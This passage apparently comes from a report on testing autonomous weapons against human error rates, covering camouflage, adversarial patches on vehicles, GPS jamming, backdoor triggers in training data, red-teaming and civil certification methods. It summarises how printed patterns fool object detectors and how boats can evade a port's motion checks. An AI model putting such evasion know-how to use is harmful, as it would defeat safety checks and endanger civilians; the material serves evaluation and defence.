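The army also cannot count on the software to warn it, because according to the National Academies, AI models cannot robustly detect when an input is unlike anything in their training data. The Academies are particularly worried about backdoors, in which an opponent tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. They consider testing for every possible trigger intractable, so they recommend monitoring the model for drops in performance during use, and using red teams, groups of testers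 who play the opponent.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that if a weapon kept learning during a war, an opponent could also distort what it observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts. Most AI systems, however, don't learn after deployment.

### How much deception removes an advantage

A simple model shows how little deception it may take. Let *q* be the share of encounters in which the opponent uses deception, *e₀* the weapon's error rate in ordinary encounters, and *e₁* its error rate in deceptive ones. Its overall rate is:

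*p* = (1 − *q*)*e₀* + *q* × *e₁*

Suppose that tests without deception found an error rate of 0.5%, that the weapon is wrong in 20% of deceptive encounters, and that soldiers are wrong 2% of the time. Without deception, the weapon is four times as good as the soldiers. To find where the advantage disappears, set *p* equal to the human rate, *h*, and solve for *q*:

*q* = (*h* − *e₀*) / (*e₁* − *e₀*) = (2 − 0.5) / (20 − 0.5) ≈ 7.7%

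So deception in one encounter out of thirteen removes the weapon's fourfold advantage. If deception occurs in 20% of encounters, the weapon's error rate is 4.4%, more than twice the soldiers'.

The answer depends heavily on *e₁*. If the weapon is wrong in half of deceptive encounters, the opponent needs to try to deceive it in only about 3% of all encounters, but if it is wrong in 5% of them, the opponent needs to try in a third. Testers can measure *e₁* for disguises they stage themselves, but not for disguises nobody has thought of. Before the war they can only guess at *q*, which the opponent will raise if deception works.

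The model also holds the human rate fixed at 2%, which is unfair to the weapon because deception works on people too.

### Wasted munitions and endangered civilians

An attack on an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a munition, which may matter a great deal to a commander, but it is not a wrongful engagement because it hurts nobody entitled to protection. A fair comparison of wrongful engagements by weapons and by soldiers should therefore leave such attacks out of *e₁*. Otherwise a weapon could fail the comparison for hitting decoys even if it never harmed a civilian.

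Other deceptions put civilians in danger. A dummy launcher beside a block of flats can draw an attack that kills the residents. Fighters who dress as civilians or drive civilian cars make real civilians look suspicious. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of defences against explosive drone boats, describes Red Sea attacks in which the Houthis used fishing boats as camouflage. It also notes that attack boats have carried dummies so that they look crewed. After a few such attacks, a port's defenders would have good reason to distrust every fishing boat, as would engineers who retrained a weapon on footage of the attacks.

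Spoofing can defeat a geographical limit, even if a designer has proved mathematically that the weapon will obey it. If an opponent feeds the weapon a false position, it can attack the wrong town, or a hospital that the army has programmed in as a no-fire area, although the proof is still valid.

Even camouflage that only hides tanks can endanger civilians indirectly. Suppose that a weapon attacks 95% of the tanks it meets and 1% of the civilian trucks, until the enemy camouflages its tanks and the weapon attacks only 60% of them. The army can lower the recognition threshold to find the hidden tanks again, but the weapon may then attack 5% of the trucks, five times the earlier rate. If the army left the threshold alone, the weapon would miss more tanks but attack no more trucks, so the danger depends on how the army responds to the camouflage.

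### Experiments on camouflaged vehicles and printed patterns

The best recent figures for ordinary military camouflage come from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), by Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and Radboud University. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from other sensors as well as ordinary cameras. The detector's mean average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding each vehicle, naming its type and marking its position.

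That is a large drop, but the score is not an error rate and can't go into the formula as *e₁*. The photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which a person could usually see the vehicle, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. All the types were military, so the experiment doesn't show how often camouflage leads software to confuse tanks with civilian trucks. It does bear on friendly fire, because the types included the German-made Leopard 2 tank, which Ukraine uses, and the Russian T-90.

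Other researchers have tried patterns that a computer designs to confuse a detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, inserted such patterns into aerial photographs of cars. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's mean average precision fell from 56.2 to 6.0. They attribute the drop mainly to the pattern's design, but a random pattern of the same size caused about 70% of that drop, lowering the score to 20.0, so much of the effect came from covering part of the car.

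They also report results for printed patterns on and around three real cars, filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's confidence that it was looking at a vehicle fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. A weapon might still detect the car, depending on its confidence threshold. The attackers also had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, and the table of physical results cites a 2022 paper, so the footage may be several years old. The most useful finding for testers is that a purely digital test can be wrong about which patterns are the greater threat. Patterns laid around the car reduced the detector's confidence most in edited photographs, but patterns on the roof generally worked better on the real cars.

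Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found weaker effects when they used only patterns that could be printed and fitted on a vehicle. In simulated images from almost directly overhead, one pattern succeeded against one recognition model in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It also stopped working as the camera moved away from the vertical. Against four object detectors, the failure rate with the patterns was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than with an ordinary decal of the same size.

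Shrestha and colleagues then photographed a printed pattern on two die-cast model vehicles. The pattern never worked in the 21 pairs of pictures taken within the simulated range of heights. The same arithmetic used for a record without errors gives an upper bound of 13.3% on the pattern's true success rate, which is above the 12.1% predicted by the simulation. The physical test was therefore too small to show that the pattern fails outside a computer, as they say.

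These experiments mostly measure whether a target can hide. For wrongful engagements, it matters more how often deception makes a protected person or object look like a target, which none of these figures measures. The 20% in the worked example is an assumption. The real value could be much lower, which would make deception a smaller obstacle to parity than the example suggests.

### DARPA's work on testing with an opponent

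The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires its operational test office to evaluate the weapons it oversees under realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", as the National Academies quote it. In *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), DARPA, the department's research agency, said that the means of doing this for AI were poor. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the system's inner workings.

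An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, looked for general defences against such attacks. A newer one, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team that can attack military AI during operational tests. According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, says there is no well-developed capability to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities.

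DARPA also says in its description of the programme that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Neither critics nor developers can be sure whether a pattern that defeats a detector in a laboratory will also defeat a drone over a smoky town.

A good red team would narrow the gap, because it would look for the worst disguise instead of sampling typical ones. If it found a disguise that fooled the weapon 30% of the time, the developer would know that the worst case is at least that bad. If no disguise worked, the weapon might be robust, or the red team might have missed one that an enemy could find.

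### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Serbian forces made wide use of dummy tanks and guns during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999. NATO said that September that it had hit 93 tanks. Barry and Thomas, in Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), reported that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 destroyed. The difference can't be treated as the number of decoys hit, because pilots may have hit some tanks twice or missed others, and NATO argued that the Serbs had removed many wrecks. But an estimate of the pilots' accuracy based on the record compiled from the air would be very different from one based on the ground search.

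In Ukraine, wooden replicas of an American rocket launcher drew at least 10 Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, as Hudson reported in The Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (2022). The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had reason to exaggerate. It shows that cheap decoys can fool a modern army, but not how often they do, because we don't know how many missiles the Russians fired at real launchers or how many replicas they ignored.

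People chose the targets in both cases, so the results don't show how autonomous weapons would have performed against the decoys. They are good evidence, though, that soldiers' error rates also change when the enemy adapts.

### Excalibur shells under jamming

The clearest measured case of results going out of date is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses no machine learning. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell then steers itself with inertial sensors, which track its movement, and corrections from GPS, as the Kyiv Post explains.

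In early 2023, Ukrainian crews firing GPS-guided shells hit their targets more than 50% of the time. Within months the rate had fallen below 10%, which Ukrainian assessments attributed to Russian GPS jamming. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* relays these findings from confidential documents that The Washington Post obtained. Global Conflict Hub (2024) adds that the crews fired fewer shells later in the period, so the lower rate probably comes from a smaller sample. Still, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance unless the later sample was tiny.

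Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* mentions a ground-launched bomb with the same problem. Leaked American documents also described concern about jamming of the JDAM, a GPS guidance kit for bombs, but RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* says exact information on how well the Ukrainian version worked was not public.

The 50% figure came from combat in the same war and against the same enemy, so it was as representative as evidence can be, yet it held for only a few months. This makes the case more worrying than one in which a weapon does well on a test range and badly in battle. However, jamming disrupts navigation rather than recognition, and a miss is a wrongful engagement only if the shell hits someone it shouldn't. The case shows that an opponent can quickly make a performance figure worthless, but it doesn't tell us how long it would take to make a recogniser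 attack civilians.

### Whether soldiers would do better

If deception also fools soldiers, the comparison should include a higher error rate for them too. Suppose soldiers are wrong 2% of the time in ordinary encounters and 10% of the time in deceptive ones, while the weapon's rates are still 0.5% and 20%. The weapon then loses its advantage when about 13% of encounters are deceptive, instead of 7.7%. If both are wrong in 20% of deceptive encounters, the weapon stays ahead unless every encounter is deceptive, when the two are equal.

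There is plenty of evidence that people miss things. Reifschneider cites a simulated security-camera watch in which two-thirds of the operators failed to notice an important event on their assigned screens, and experienced staff did no better than novices. Some researchers design camouflage to work on both people and recognition software. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing whose pattern is meant to hide the wearer from human observers and drones' recognition software, and reports that it significantly reduced detection in tests on several detectors.

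But an opponent will use different tricks against machines than against soldiers. A strange printed pattern on the roof of a truck, for example, may lower a detector's confidence while a person still recognizes the truck. A fair test would therefore compare how machines and soldiers each perform against an opponent who has adapted to them, and nobody seems to have run one. The vehicle experiments don't compare the software with soldiers looking at the same pictures, let alone at pictures chosen to fool soldiers. Testers can't treat the rate at which soldiers are fooled as fixed, but they have no other figure to use.

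### Using several sensors

A dummy tank that fools a camera may not fool a heat sensor or a radar. If a weapon fires only when its sensors agree, the opponent has to fool all of them at once, which should cost more and happen less often.

Reifschneider tested this idea for a port that uses cameras and radar to defend against drone boats. Printed patterns on the hull hid a boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, but they never made the software label it as harmless traffic in 420 attempts. A boat hidden from the camera still shows up on radar, so a simple check for boats that appear only on radar would catch it. A boat physically disguised as a fishing craft passes that check, because both the camera and the radar detect it.

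He therefore added a check on whether the boat moves like the kind of vessel it resembles. In simulated attacks, boats labelled as recreational turned straight towards the port from within four nautical miles, at 15 to 20 knots. A limit on how fast the boat approaches flagged 94–95% of them, while a simple speed limit flagged about 12%. Using both limits together also flagged 4.9% of innocent vessels, and 12.3% of innocent recreational ones. This may be acceptable if a patrol goes out to look at the flagged boats. A weapon that fired at everything flagged would attack about one in eight innocent pleasure boats, far more than sailors plausibly would.

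An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them, but then needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from six nautical miles away. Turning towards the port at the last moment can cut the warning to a minute or less. The results come from a simulation that used tracks from ships' transponders in place of radar. They partly support the reply, because a second sensor made deception slower and more awkward, but defenders still had to choose between missing attackers and suspecting civilians.

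### Correcting the whole fleet

When soldiers fall for a trick, the lesson spreads slowly and some units never hear of it, but an army can send a software correction to every drone in a night. Stein and colleagues retrained a detector on photographs to which an image-editing model had added artificial camouflage. They used no pictures of really camouflaged vehicles, yet the detector's score on such vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and its score on uncamouflaged ones did not fall.

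That recovers a little under half of the score lost to camouflage. Scores improved for foliage and netting, but the average for multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although scores varied enough between training runs that this drop may be chance. Another version, trained more on multi-spectral camouflage, scored 79.8 on it but only 64.9 overall. An opponent who watched for such differences would know which camouflage to use next.

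Shared software also helps the opponent, since a disguise that fools one drone will probably fool the rest, whereas a few among a thousand soldiers may notice something odd. So it matters whether the army can correct its software faster than the opponent finds new tricks. Suppose the opponent needs 30 days to find a weakness, the army then needs 5 days to repair it, and the opponent uses the trick in half of all encounters during those 5 days. Averaged over the 35 days, deception affects about 7% of encounters, and the weapon in the worked example has an error rate of 1.9%, just below the soldiers' 2%. If the repair takes 15 days, the average error rate rises to about 3.75%.

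Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), of the German research institute fortiss, think military AI needs repairs within days. In *Software-Defined Defence*, they say that the software must evolve in days or hours, while armies buy the hardware over decades. But their timetable puts a baseline for testing against opponents in 2026–2027 and a demonstration of step-by-step certification in 2027–2029. At present, an army that updates its weapons that quickly will probably do so faster than anyone can properly test the result.

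In the example with a 5-day repair, each version of the software lasts 35 days. An army would need between eight and nine checked attacks a day to collect 299 before the next version replaced it. It could instead pool the attacks of successive versions and test whether the updating process as a whole keeps wrongful engagements below the human rate. This is a sensible measure, and the army might collect enough attacks for it. But to predict the next version's performance from the result, the army would have to assume that the opponent's next idea will be no better than the previous ones.

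## Safety certification in aviation, cars and medicine, and what transfers to weapons

People trust their lives to airliners, cars and medical devices, which, like autonomous weapons, depend on software that nobody can test in every condition it will meet. If regulators can approve that software, an army might use the same methods to approve an autonomous weapon. Each field has its own rules about what a developer must show, with what evidence and to whom.

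### Aviation

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that each system failure that could destroy an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators originally set this target so that new designs would be no worse than existing airliners, which had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours. System faults caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed, rather arbitrarily, that about 100 different failures could each destroy an aircraft, and divided that rate equally among them.

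For the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, no one can show by testing that software meets this target. Regulators instead accept evidence of how carefully people wrote and checked it. DO-178C, the usual standard, has five levels. At level A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must check 30 of them. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program fires only if it is inside the permitted area, has recognised a tank and has received no order to abort. Four tests are enough to show this, one in which all three conditions hold and one for each condition failing alone.

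This works badly for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set by training. A handful of images might run every line of code in a recogniser without showing whether it can tell a tank from a truck. The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), accepts that with machine learning, engineers often lose the link between a requirement and the software meant to meet it. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the standards body SAE International, reviews the existing aerospace standards to establish why engineers cannot rely on them for machine learning.

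EASA's learning assurance process extends certification checks to the data and training behind a model. Developers specify the conditions in which the system will work and show that their data represent those conditions. They justify how they trained the model and test it on data not used in training. They test it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its behaviour. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. An autonomous weapon would be closer to level 3, in which the machine acts with much less supervision.

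EASA (2024) published research on how to show that data are representative and how to guarantee that a model is robust and will perform as well on unseen data. An airline can at least collect images of the runways its aircraft will use, whereas an army can't collect images of a future war.

The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning is late. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE was aiming to publish it by the end of 2025, but by that August SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An analysis of what it leaves out about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error,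 is due in mid-2027. An army that wanted to borrow this standard would therefore have had only a draft to work from.

### Cars

Carmakers use different standards for different kinds of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken brake controller. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. Hazards with the worst combination of ratings require the strictest development process, and dangerous random hardware faults must occur less than about once in 100 million hours.

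A driverless car can also kill someone when nothing in it is broken, for instance because its software mistook a cyclist for a shadow. ISO 21448 covers this danger, which is much closer to a wrongful engagement than a malfunction is. It requires engineers to make known hazardous situations acceptably safe and to search for unknown ones, using simulation, test tracks and road driving, until they have good reason to think that few remain. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on the car's computers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning, including the training data and monitoring in use.

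UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The standard lists the subjects that the case has to cover but doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. Someone independent of the developers must assess the case, and the company must keep measuring whether the case's assumptions hold on the road.

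European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate and demand recalls afterwards. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars, but companies largely decide for themselves whether their cars are safe enough. Waymo's *Safety Impact* explains that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, approves each new version of its software under its own safety framework and safety case. The company then uses its crash record to check whether that process worked.

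### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's crash record is the fullest civil attempt to show that a machine performs as well as humans. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is only slightly more. Waymo mostly compares injuries and airbag deployments, which are far more common than deaths.

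Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death for the human drivers and 3 for Waymo, a reduction of 95%. Three is a small number, so chance could have affected it considerably. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%, from about 1,024 to 183, and it varies by type:

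| Crashes with a reported injury | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear crashes include those in which another car ran into the back of a Waymo. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an estimated 13 for human drivers, a difference that could be due to chance. An overall average conceals this sort of variation, and a weapon could likewise match soldiers overall while being worse at recognising ambulances.

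Figures for single cities can mislead too. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have none about 15% of the time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the human crash rate. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. The correction uses national figures, but underreporting may vary by city. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The human rate of serious crashes is also almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so Waymo gives more weight to human rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because states publish only annual averages for the distance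 people drive. None of the cities gets much snow.

The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could be safer than this average and still be worse than an alert person. Waymo says no one has good enough data on how far sober drivers drive to make that comparison. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of American road deaths, so leaving them out would narrow a gap of 95% but leave most of it.

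*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the crashes come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counting only crashes that someone would probably have reported to the police. It found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's own figure, but it covers a different period and a different kind of crash.

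This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile in these cities than human drivers would have. So it is possible to verify that a machine performs at least one dangerous task as well as humans do.

### Medicine

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to give the Food and Drug Administration results from controlled trials. Researchers usually decide at random which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or the existing treatment. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference in their health is probably due to the drug. An army could in principle assign similar missions at random to soldiers or to an autonomous weapon. But the civilians at risk would not have agreed to take part, and researchers would still have to find out what each attack hit.

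Most medical devices that use AI take an easier route to the American market, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, is an exception. The developer froze the software and tested it at ten ordinary clinics against minimum accuracy rates set in advance. Specialists at a separate centre used more detailed images to determine which patients had the disease. Among 819 patients, the software detected 87% of those with the disease, above the minimum of 85%, and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, above the minimum of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be below the minimum.

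A good trial of an autonomous weapon would look much like this one. It would measure both kinds of error, involve ordinary users and have outsiders establish the ground truth. But the FDA could assume that diabetic eyes would look the same the following year, which may not be true of military targets.

Drug trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Companies therefore have to pass on reports of serious harm to the FDA after approval. The reports alone don't give a rate, because the FDA may not know how many people took the drug. Researchers also look at hospital and insurance records for this reason.

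Software creates a further problem, because a company may want to retrain a model soon after the FDA has approved it. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. For example, it might use images from new scanners to retrain a model that reads lung scans, provided that the new version misses no more cancers than the old one on images set aside for testing. It would have to apply again to start diagnosing heart disease with the same device.

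### What changes in a war

Waymo's result and the FDA's approvals depend on conditions that mostly hold in civilian use: no one is trying to make the system fail, its surroundings change slowly, someone records how much it is used, the law requires accident reports, and an outside regulator can act on them.

Road users in Phoenix gain nothing by making a driverless taxi crash, but people with a motive to interfere with such taxis have found it easy. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping safely is the right response on a street, but a weapon that stops whenever it cannot interpret its surroundings may be useless to the soldiers relying on it. JSP 936 therefore tells developers to consider whether a system should shut down safely or keep working when an adversary pushes it outside the conditions it was designed for.

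Some civilian systems also face intelligent opponents. Airport screening has to detect weapons that people have hidden, and bank fraud detection has to catch criminals who change their methods when they are blocked. One could argue that if these systems can be evaluated, autonomous weapons can be too.

Both examples support the reply up to a point. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Bombs exploded on aircraft so rarely that the screening would have looked excellent from that record alone, so testers who play the enemy can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the ordinary record. But the 67 failures only measure how screeners did against those investigators, not their chance of stopping the next real attacker, who may be less skilled or have a better idea.

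Banks come closer to measuring a current error rate. They process enormous numbers of payments, and customers usually complain within weeks if someone steals from them or the bank wrongly blocks a purchase. A bank can therefore see that a new kind of fraud is getting through, retrain its software and check whether losses fall. It doesn't have to prove in advance what share of fraud it will miss, and it can refund customers for its mistakes. If a drone wrongly attacks a civilian truck, the driver may die, and if he survives, he probably has no way to tell the army. Performance can be measured even when there is an opponent, but this is much harder when the people who know about the errors can't report them, and learning from errors is much more dangerous when nobody can reverse them.

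Waymo can also keep its cars' driving conditions fairly stable. It adds one city at a time and can keep its cars parked in weather they can't handle. Hospitals change their scanners, but they know when. In a war, shelling can make a street unrecognisable overnight, and the army may need the weapon most right then. The fourfold difference between the rates for human drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix was within one country, in peacetime, under much the same traffic laws. Differences between two fronts in a war could easily be larger.

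Counting exposure means counting every occasion when an error could have happened. For cars, this is the distance driven. Waymo knows its own mileage exactly, but says that a lack of detailed data on how much people drive often prevents a better comparison. For soldiers, exposure would include every vehicle and person they decided not to shoot. State transportation departments add up miles driven each year, but these decisions are not routinely counted.

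A comparison must also use the same units for both sides. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has had one in 100. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous if its one crash in 100 miles is compared with their one in 200. The same mistake is easy to make with weapons. If three soldiers fire at one farm truck, an army could record one wrongful engagement or three, and that choice could change whether the soldiers or a drone appear to make more mistakes.

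Missing reports also bias the comparison, probably in opposite directions for cars and weapons. Human drivers don't report many of their crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones, so the gaps in the data tend to make the machine look worse than it is. A military has no comparable duty to report its weapons' mistakes to an outside body. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, he or someone near him often realises it, but when a drone does, there may be nobody from its own side there to notice. The gaps would therefore probably make the weapon look better than it is.

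A defence ministry buys the weapon, tests it and decides whether it is good enough, whereas the FDA and EASA do not buy or use the products they judge. Under JSP 936, a senior civil servant in the ministry, or exceptionally ministers, must decide whether to approve the riskiest uses of AI. Armed forces can create some independence internally. After a Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate air safety separately from the people who fly the aircraft. But the authority mainly protects British crews and people under British flight paths. Foreign civilians whom a weapon might mistake for soldiers have no vote in Britain and little influence over its regulators.

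Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether current AI was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and they had no outside judge to settle the question. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the technology trade body techUK, says they had "no shared basis for resolving that disagreement" and calls this a failure of assurance. If the dispute had involved a carmaker, NHTSA could at least have demanded the company's records.

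### Tools that armies can borrow

Much of what engineers do before certification does not require any of these conditions. In a hazard analysis, they list the ways a system could cause harm, what could lead to each, and what would prevent it. For a drone that attacks outside its permitted area, the causes might include a wrong map, a software fault and a false satellite signal. The designers could make the drone disarm itself whenever its satellite position does not match the one calculated from its inertial sensors. They can do this without knowing how likely a false signal is. An army can add the enemy's likely tricks to the list, although it will miss those that nobody thinks of.

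An operating envelope, which car engineers call an operational design domain, is also useful in war. JSP 936 requires developers to test across the whole envelope, including its edges and realistic edge cases, and to show that the system behaves safely outside it. Users then have to monitor whether they are still inside it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through how an imaginary American targeting program would plan its tests. It finds that official guidance explicitly covers testing across operating conditions only if the program adds supplementary AI guidance to the core rules. A limit on where a weapon may operate reduces what its makers need to show, but they can't use it to detect changes an opponent makes inside the limit, such as putting heaters in civilian trucks.

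An assurance case makes assumptions like this visible. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a computer model of British airspace, describes the usual parts. The case starts with a goal claim, for example that a drone makes wrongful engagements no more often than soldiers do when it attacks armoured vehicles in a declared stretch of desert. The context specifies the drone, its users and its surroundings. The developer then breaks the goal claim into smaller ones, such as that the drone stays inside the area and that it rarely mistakes trucks for tanks, and supports each with evidence. The developer must also write down the assumptions, including that civilian trucks in the area do not give off heat like tanks. If a patrol finds heaters in trucks, anyone reading the case can see that the claim about mistaking trucks for tanks is no longer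 supported.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes assurance cases for American defence systems, which developers would maintain throughout a system's use. A maintained case suits war better than a certificate issued once, but it is still an argument, and a well-organised argument can be wrong. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that it is hard to set objective criteria for accepting a case, so two auditors may disagree about the same one. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science, and suppliers may want to hide parts of their design. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti say in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025) that the arguments for autonomous AI still have gaps compared with those for conventional safety-critical systems.

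*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests relying on the AI as little as possible, by surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can check by conventional means and that stop it from doing harm. As with mathematical proof, this is easier for keeping a weapon inside a boundary on a map than for sparing civilians, because the simpler component would have to recognise civilians, which probably takes machine learning again. The paper acknowledges this difficulty for systems that have to perceive their surroundings, such as self-driving cars.

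Change control may be the most valuable practice for an army to copy, since it will need to update its weapons often. Before a war, it could agree a plan with its testers that allowed engineers to retrain a recogniser on newly camouflaged tanks. The new version would have to find more of those tanks, without targeting more civilian trucks, in a sealed set of images that the engineers had never seen. Engineers could not use the plan to add a new category of target, such as people. JSP 936 similarly requires developers to test an updated system for both its old and its new behaviour. The plan would let engineers make careful updates quickly while preventing hasty changes. But sealed images stay relevant for longer in the FDA's case, because lung cancer does not change in response to a new version. An army would have to keep replacing its images as the enemy adapted.

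The numbers from these methods transfer less easily than the methods themselves. When a regulator approves an aircraft, it expects the failure rates to stay roughly the same for decades. An army can follow the same procedures and document its results just as thoroughly, but the enemy can change the conditions under which those results hold. A developer also can't use a good civilian safety record as evidence for a weapon. A camera system that has avoided pedestrians for millions of miles has mostly encountered people who were in plain view and not disguised as something else.

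### The British rules and two proposals

JSP 936 similarly says that programmes should adopt civil standards where possible but must also deal with the "military delta", the difference between civil and military conditions. If the ministry buys a civilian robot, for example, it has to identify that difference and test how far the robot's performance drops, paying particular attention to what an adversary might do.

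The directive also allows a standard close to parity. Where AI replaces a human decision, developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before, and the target may be performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent". Its example is route planning, for which an army could measure how often human planners send vehicles the wrong way. For choosing targets, the ministry would need a human error rate that no one has measured properly. "Globally" apparently also means that a system could be worse in one respect if it made up for this in others. For example, a weapon that endangered medics more than human soldiers do could still pass if it endangered farmers less.

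The Ministry of Defence requires the official who owns the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate for what the system will do. It does not set a scale of dependability or a required level of confidence. If a system is so difficult to assure that the risk is too great, the ministry must not adopt it. But in the cover note, the ministry describes its directive as in many respects an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet.

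PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 study by Cockburn and Farrow, which found eight areas in which the directive is hard to apply, including judging whether the evidence and argument are adequate. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that British reforms have made buying faster without adapting contracts to how AI works. Outsiders can't check the details of JSP 936 because its second part is not public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a resource developed with Ministry of Defence scientists.

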